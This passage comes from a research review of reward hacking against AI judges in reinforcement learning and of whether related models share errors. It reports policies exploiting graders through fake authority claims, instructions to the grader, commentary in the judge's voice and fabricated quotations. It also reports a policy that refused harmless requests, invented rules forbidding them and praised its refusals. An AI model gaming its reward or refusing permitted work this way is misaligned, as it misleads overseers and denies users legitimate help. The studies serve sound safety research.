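The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on math problems. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and a rule-based checker supplied the gold label. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of response that make no real attempt at the problem, such as random characters, bare assertions of correctness and instructions to the grader. Earlier tests with fixed answers had shown that some judges accept such responses.

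The policy almost never wrote the patterns by itself, with only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses falling into any of the 14 categories. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. They varied how often each pattern appeared across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it.

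The policy learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2.

Six further runs were a sharper test. The researchers seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. In one run, the starting policy and judge had these values:

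| Pattern | Share of policy's responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Proof claimed but not worked out | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

With 256 responses per step, the first exposure is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. The unworked proof fooled the judge more easily, but the claim of authority received about two and a half times as many rewards per step, and the policy exploited it first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction in four runs, and the policy's production rate alone would have given the wrong one in the other two.

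Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was close to 280 divided by the exposure, as if a pattern had to be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before the model began to exploit it. For the run in the table, the predicted start was step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60.

The false-positive rate still helps distinguish exploited patterns from unexploited ones. Across the 24 core runs, an exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and a higher exposure 97.4% of the time. However, the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent.

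A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that developers had fine-tuned to make this judge was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on real attempts but much more likely to accept some empty ones.

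### Why hard prompts matter

The judges accepted the patterns equally often on easy and hard problems, but exploitation occurred only on the hard ones. The original policy solved the hard problems about 17% of the time and the easy ones about 76% of the time.

The way GRPO calculates advantages can explain this. In a group of eight responses, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response has the advantage

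√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted response's advantage is 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight responses, but only 0.54 if it accepts six. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

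A pattern must also earn more reward on average than the policy's other responses, or training will discourage it. The judge accepted the claim of authority in the table 61% of the time, but accepted only about 21% of the starting policy's responses to hard problems. On easy problems, it accepted about 64% of ordinary responses, so the same pattern would have earned less reward than they did on average.

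This supports the earlier argument that a policy gains little from a judge's error when it can give the right answer. A developer who moves to harder tasks as the policy improves could therefore keep recreating the conditions for exploitation. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### Patches and later takeovers

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. Once most of the policy's responses contain that pattern, the average acceptance rate approaches the pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In four of the two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate. In three of those four, the other pattern had taken over by step 300.

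To simulate a patch, the researchers repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy found another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the first. Fixing flaws one at a time may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if the policy already produces several patterns that the judge accepts.

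### Features that accompany good work

The 14 patterns take the place of an answer, whereas most of the biases in fixed tests concern features that a good answer can also have. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such features with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to an AI judge:

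score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favored feature, otherwise 0)

One copy of Qwen3.5-27B produces the clean score by checking the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Another copy checks for the favored feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives only the total. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can identify when reward hacking begins. They define this as the training step by which the gap between total and clean scores has widened and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring answers.

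They tested four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations.

| Task | Favored feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
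| Health | Friendly closing remarks | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. For example, if 10% of bad answers contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean about 5.6% of good answers contained it.

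Hacking generally began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces those answers, it also reinforces the feature, which makes it more common and gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. A feature that usually appears in bad answers is not reinforced in this way.

The odds ratio doesn't measure how often the policy writes the feature, though. Self-praise might have taken longer to spread because it was rarer, as the exposure formula predicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two combinations in which no hacking occurred. Six runs are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

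Self-praise rose late in training, whereas in the planted-error experiments described earlier, a rare trigger that appeared mostly in bad answers usually faded. The checker in those experiments was pass/fail, so a correct answer gained nothing from containing the trigger. In CHERRL, a good answer with self-praise outscores an equally good answer without it, so the policy can raise its score by adding self-praise to good answers. Graded scores may therefore allow more exploits that can be combined with good answers.

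The onset also depended on the size of the bonus. For the favored words in health answers, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

Once exploitation began, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus, while the favored words spread from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps.

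A policy could still improve with training while exploiting a bias. On a health benchmark, the policy that exploited particular words scored 44.4, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the added bias. The policy that exploited self-praise scored 36.1, which was worse than the untrained model.

CHERRL's clean score comes from an AI judge, which may have biases of its own. Two of the researchers checked a small sample by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reasonably close, but the check can't rule out a bias that affects only a few kinds of answer.

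### A judge weaker than its policy

Developers may come to rely on an older or smaller model to grade a stronger one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The tasks were competition-style math problems, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

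The policy's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. The policy had learned to write with unearned authority, take unjustified shortcuts and claim that problems were flawed. It also learned to insert commentary in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. Less than a third of the way through training, this commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions.

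These solutions also made the judge's written evaluations more superficial and shortened them from about 3,000 words to 500, although the judge's parameters were frozen. Testing the judge on ordinary solutions would not have shown this decline.

Kenton and colleagues then tried debate. One copy of the policy writes a solution, another writes a critique, and the judge reads both before deciding whether the solution's final answer is correct. If the solver's reward is 0.75, the critic's is 0.25, so the critic gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. Both roles use the same parameters, and training updates them together.

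| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak instead of falling afterwards. This matters most when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

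The 45% is a rough estimate, because only one run used the correct answers as its reward. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch for the solver, so some of their stability could come from slower training.

Debate gave the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions.

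When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the policy hacked it sooner. Letting the solver answer the critique largely offset this, but critics facing the weakened judge often fabricated quotations from the solution.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and asking the policy to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

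Training also overrode instructions in the prompt, moving the policy toward what earned reward. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did so. Another told the solver to give wrong answers, but the policy learned to ignore this and solve the problems, reaching similar peak accuracy.

### Errors that also fool the gold judge

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so an experiment needs another gold label. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores, then used the fine-tuned models as judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

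Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Scores from the training judge rose toward the maximum of 9, while scores from the gold judge eventually collapsed. With larger training judges, the gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse.

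Policies trained with the main 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their gold scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. But in all 100 outputs that the researchers inspected from the most successful policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, the policy refused harmless requests, invented rules that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal.

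The gold judge gave these refusals high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target this kind of output. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the small Llama policy above Gemini 2.5.

The judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers didn't predict the result. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect.

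| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The last two judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, produced opposite results when one had learned from this reasoning and the other had not. Learning from the reasoning wasn't enough by itself, since gold scores still fell with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and with a judge trained on very brief reasoning.

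One explanation is that a judge that copies another judge's reasoning also inherits some of its errors, so a policy that learned to fool the copy could also fool the original. The gold label would then miss the reward hacking because of shared training data. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the copied reasoning could also have made the judge resistant to simpler exploits, leaving the policy to find one that works on many models.

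The Arena-Hard result is inconclusive. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack. In addition, the policies based on the two Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy.

### Errors that nobody planted

Two of the four experiments depended on flaws or habits that researchers had added. CHERRL added a bias to the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used the judges' real errors but had to teach the policy to trigger them, and its three control runs without this seeding showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Its results therefore show which pattern training favors when the policy already produces several, but not how often an ordinary policy would start producing one.

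In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, small policies also learned to exploit judges with no seeded patterns or added bias, by writing fluent but wrong solutions to math problems. These solutions look much more like ordinary work than random characters do, so they would be harder to find with a list of known flaws.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar trend in medical questions. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers met each criterion in a rubric, and a panel of stronger models to check its decisions. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited as training progressed, about 39% were credited wrongly at first, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. The pattern was the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which is some evidence that it isn't limited to very small models.

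Gupta and Joshi found no such trend with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. But when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric described a good answer imperfectly, so a policy could exploit it even when the judge applied it correctly.

Newer judges may be less vulnerable to the crudest exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted a single pattern on about 85% of problems and almost never accepted the other 13. The other accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. These results are little evidence of how well either model resists a plausible wrong answer.

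Using mathematics also has a drawback. Researchers can trust the gold label, but it only marks a final answer as right or wrong. Open-ended work has many degrees of quality, so a model may have more chances to raise a good answer's score without improving the answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in open-ended work. The experiments on open-ended tasks also had to use AI judgments as gold labels, and these may share errors with the judge being studied.

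### Discovery by sampling

Trial and error, which taught a model to write fake Python, could explain all of the exploits in these experiments without the policy having to predict its judge. Learning speeds up as a successful pattern becomes more common and is rewarded more often.

The two-pattern runs are the best evidence for this account. A policy that could foresee its judge's verdicts would have reason to choose the pattern that the judge accepted at the higher rate. That pattern was the rarer one in all six runs, and in four of them the policy started with the more common one. In the other two, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate also had the higher exposure, so those runs don't distinguish foresight from trial and error. In the main runs, the policy had also been rewarded between 234 and 804 times for each exploited pattern before the researchers counted it as exploited, and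 foresight would have made most of that practice unnecessary.

This evidence comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which may have been too weak to predict much about a judge. The debate experiment used a more capable policy, but its prompt stated that a judge would evaluate the solution and might be less capable than the policy. Some of the solutions discussed how to win and be rewarded. The policy could have used the information in the prompt to target the judge's weaknesses, though trial and error would produce the same results.

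Exploits may be easier to learn than real skills because the same exploit works on many problems, so the policy gets more practice at it. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards based on correct answers did. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

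However, sampling is unlikely to find very rare exploits. If a policy would write an exploit once in a million responses, a run of 300 steps with 256 responses each has only about a 7% chance of producing it, and a single reward would probably not be enough to establish it. Prediction would make the most difference for such rare errors, which experiments of this size are unlikely to reveal.

A common origin could also help a policy that predicts nothing. Suppose a policy writes pattern A in 2% of its responses and pattern B in 0.2%, and consider two judges that are equally lenient on average:

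| Judge | False-positive rate for A | False-positive rate for B | Exposure of A | Exposure of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient toward the policy's rare pattern | 10% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Lenient toward the policy's common pattern | 90% | 10% | 4.61 | 0.05 |

In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. By that standard, only the second judge would be at risk of exploitation. A judge related to the policy would resemble the second one if it tended to accept the mistakes the policy tended to make. None of the four experiments varied the judge's origin while holding its quality fixed, so they don't show whether related judges do this.

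## Do models of common origin make the same mistakes?

Researchers have compared tens of thousands of pairs of models to find out whether related models make the same mistakes. They mostly gave both models in a pair the same questions and checked whether both models failed on the same ones, without training either model against the other.

### Measuring shared error

Two accurate models will usually agree even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and their errors are independent. On average, both will be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1, so their results match on 82. The table compares this pair with two pairs whose errors overlap.

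| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Matching results | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 81 | 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 90% accurate, overlapping errors | 86 | 6 | 92 | 0.56 |
| 60% accurate, overlapping errors | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0.58 |

The 60% accurate models match less often than the independent pair, although they fail together on 30 questions. Error consistency corrects for this. It compares the observed share of matching results with the share expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

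expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

An error consistency of 0 means that two models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they overlap completely. When the models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that this measure treats two different wrong answers as a match and ignores how confident the models were. Their measure, CAPA, uses the chance that two models would pick the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate doesn't show how often both models get the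 same question wrong.

Shared errors lower k, the share of a grader's exploitable errors that the policy gets right. If one model in each pair in the table graded the other, the grader in the first pair would be wrong on 10 questions and the policy would be right on 9 of them, so k would be about 0.9. For the second pair, k would be about 0.4.

### Developers, architectures and accuracy

Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark. When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce 33% agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

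On Hugging Face, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. On HELM, it was only 2.2 points higher for pairs from the same company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 14 points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

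Some models may also be related without anyone outside their developers knowing. Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. If researchers count pairs like this as unrelated, they will underestimate the effect of a common origin.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers, so a shared developer can't explain the trend.

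Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity affects judging. Nine judges read free-text answers from 39 models and decided whether each was correct, without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The rate at which a judge accepted a model's answers correlated with its similarity to that model, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity causes the leniency.

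One likely cause is that a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the judge, and understated that of models more accurate than the judge. Under GRPO, this leniency wouldn't cancel out within a group, because the judge would accept answers containing the shared mistake and reject correct ones.

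### Forecasts, estimates and verdicts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). These errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between models, with an average of 0.77.

This correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips and two forecasters guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error, and each forecaster's guesses add 0.04. The errors then correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though the guesses are independent. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence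 of a shared bias.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The models' average errors on each question, measured in orders of magnitude, correlated at 0.83. Extreme quantities inflate this figure, and every model's estimates leaned toward about a million. With that trend removed, more robust measures still gave correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Removing the trend also reduces the problem with Spiro's measure, since a model that always gave the same estimate would have no error left.

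In these tests, errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. But errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

Judges show a similar overlap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any reasoning. They took each decision model's 84 most confident errors on graded scales and checked the verdicts of three AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on the same cases.

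| Decision model | AI verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider (Perplexity) | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because they account for each AI judge's general tendency to give that wrong answer. But of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of these verdicts may have been defensible.

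Correlated errors also limit the benefit of using a panel of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### Reward models that share their pretraining

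Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

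The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed about which of many outputs was best. With 64 summaries to choose from, two 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they didn't. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time.

Other reward models also scored each winning summary. A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average. Winning summaries averaged 2.88 from the reward model that selected them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. About 11% of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one fine-tuning run, and another 13% was specific to one pretraining run. The remaining 76% appeared in the scores of all the reward models, and it combines real quality with errors that they all shared.

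Some of those shared errors were large. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against three of the five reward models, or against the ensemble of all five, roughly half of the trained model's answers were lists. Using different seeds changed many of the reward models' errors but did not remove this one.

### Detecting shared errors without labels

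Agreement between a judge and a policy doesn't show whether both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proposes a partial check that needs no answer key. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error.

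This check gives a minimum rate of shared error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The check finds the 6 contradictions but misses the other 4, where the models may have consistently chosen the false claim. On three datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of their shared errors. It would miss a misconception that a policy and judge both hold consistently.

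Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether choosing a checker from another family helps. They used 15 models from five families and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from each model's internal activations whether a claim was true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

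p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly higher for same-family pairs, at 9.8% compared with 8.9%. With another kind of probe, it was lower for same-family pairs, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%.

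The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share slightly more. A less accurate judge from another company could therefore share more errors with the policy than a more accurate judge from the policy's own company would.

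### Data, architecture, hard questions and faulty keys

Even unrelated models would share some errors, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model answers half the questions correctly and has an independent 40% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each model's error rate is 20%, but two models fail together on 8% of the questions, rather than the 4% expected if all questions were equally hard, so their errors correlate at 0.25. That is almost as high as the cross-family correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured. Difficulty explains less well why models choose the same wrong option, unless that option is especially plausible. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

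A faulty answer key can also make correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong and two models with independent errors are each right 95% of the time. On about 2.7% of all questions, both models will be right but marked wrong, while both will actually be wrong on about 0.25%. The most accurate models are the most affected, so faulty keys could exaggerate the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors.

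However, faulty answer keys don't seem to explain most of the overlap. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' common error by only about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labeling mistakes.

The evidence that models with the same architecture make the same mistakes is mixed. The 7.6 points that Kim and colleagues attribute to shared architecture may partly reflect shared pretraining, because the leaderboard includes many fine-tuned versions of existing models. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that using Mamba instead of a transformer may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. In the T5 experiment, models with identical architectures still disagreed considerably.

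Shared training data is a plausible cause of much of the remaining overlap, since developers use much of the same public text. Data can also pass from one company's model to another's, as in the experiments on preference leakage. Perplexity's Decider started from a Qwen model, and its published training code labels artificial examples with an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors. But none of these studies varied the training data of current models while holding their ability fixed, and Rao and Callison-Burch say their results can't separate shared training from the other explanations.

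### How much of the overlap belongs to a family

The table compares related and unrelated models on three measures. The first two rows are estimates from Kim and colleagues' regressions for models with average accuracy.

| Measure | Chance | Unrelated models | Related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, Hugging Face | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 (same company and architecture) |
| Same wrong answer, HELM | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.62 (same company) |
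| Error correlation, probes | 0 | 0.26 | 0.36 (same family) |

By these measures, roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the overlap in errors between related models also exists between unrelated ones. Most of the overlap therefore comes from what current language models have in common, or from the questions and answer keys used to test them. Switching to another company's judge would remove some shared errors but probably leave most of them.

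These averages understate the overlap between a policy and a grader built from the same checkpoint, because those two are much more alike than models that share only a developer. On HELM, a Llama 3.2 vision model and a closely related text-only Llama 3.1 model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. In the Fermi estimates, too, going from the same model to a different one reduces the overlap much more than going from a related model to an unrelated one.

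Shared mistakes alone are not evidence that one model can predict another's. Two models that both treat 1900 as a leap year will give the same wrong answer without either predicting the other's answer. A model could also learn to predict another's mistakes without making them itself, as teachers do with their students. None of these studies asked a model to predict another model's answers.

A policy could exploit a judge's factual error only where it didn't make the same error. Across the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the less accurate probe correctly rejected about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted. Even when two models' errors are correlated, one could exploit many of the other's mistakes if it could predict them.

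## Can a model predict the verdicts of a grader like itself?

Few studies have asked models to predict a grader's verdicts, but many have asked models to predict their own behavior, which is the extreme case of predicting a grader that resembles the policy. Those results are relevant to p, the chance that a policy foresees a grader's error, and to whether p is higher when the policy and grader share an origin.

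### The test for privileged access

A model may predict its own behavior well just because it has learned how language models usually behave. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which is information about a model that the model has but an outside observer doesn't. They usually give two models the same evidence about how the first one behaves, then ask both to predict what the first will do on new prompts. If the first model does better, it probably used something besides the evidence.

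Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. They asked each model how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of its output would be. They fine-tuned each model on a record of its own behavior, and a different model on the same record. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. When further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed too, which suggests that it hadn't only memorized the record.

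The advantage didn't extend to long outputs or to a model's own sycophancy. Both limits matter for grading, because a judge that reasons before deciding produces a long output, and sycophancy is one of the errors that judges and reward models make.

### Similarity as a rival explanation

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and much else, so Llama may predict itself better only because no other model in the test resembles it as closely. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation with 21 open models. Some were very similar, such as OLMo models that differed only in their random starting parameters.

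One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, where one is grammatical and the other isn't. The researchers measured each model's preference directly, as the difference between the log-probabilities it gave to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the preferences implied by every model's probabilities, including its own. If a model had privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

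Song and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that a model's answers fitted its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin or another model in its family. The fit was better between models with more similar probabilities, and once the researchers controlled for this similarity, models predicted themselves slightly worse than expected. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The researchers acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't fine-tune their models to predict themselves, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

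If A is the policy and B is its grader, A's answers represent the policy's predictions and B's probabilities represent the grader's behavior. A policy would then predict a closely related model about as well as it predicts itself. But it would predict an unrelated model almost as well, because the correlation for unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. Even the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Testing on grammar may understate how much similarity helps, since all capable models largely agree about grammar. A bias peculiar to one model family would be a better test.

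### Conflicting results from 2026

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence for privileged access by another route. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

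gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without a model's explanation of its answer and 85% with it, the gain is 25%, because their error rate falls by a quarter. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

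Mayne and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access, but similarity could also explain it. Two models can give the same answer about a patient while weighing age and blood pressure differently, and a model's own explanation comes from the system most similar to it. Comparing a model's own explanations with those of a nearly identical model would distinguish between the two possibilities.

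*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a broader study, found almost no self-knowledge. It measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. The table shows correlations between predicted and measured rates. In the first three rows, the models could read the exact test questions.

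| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
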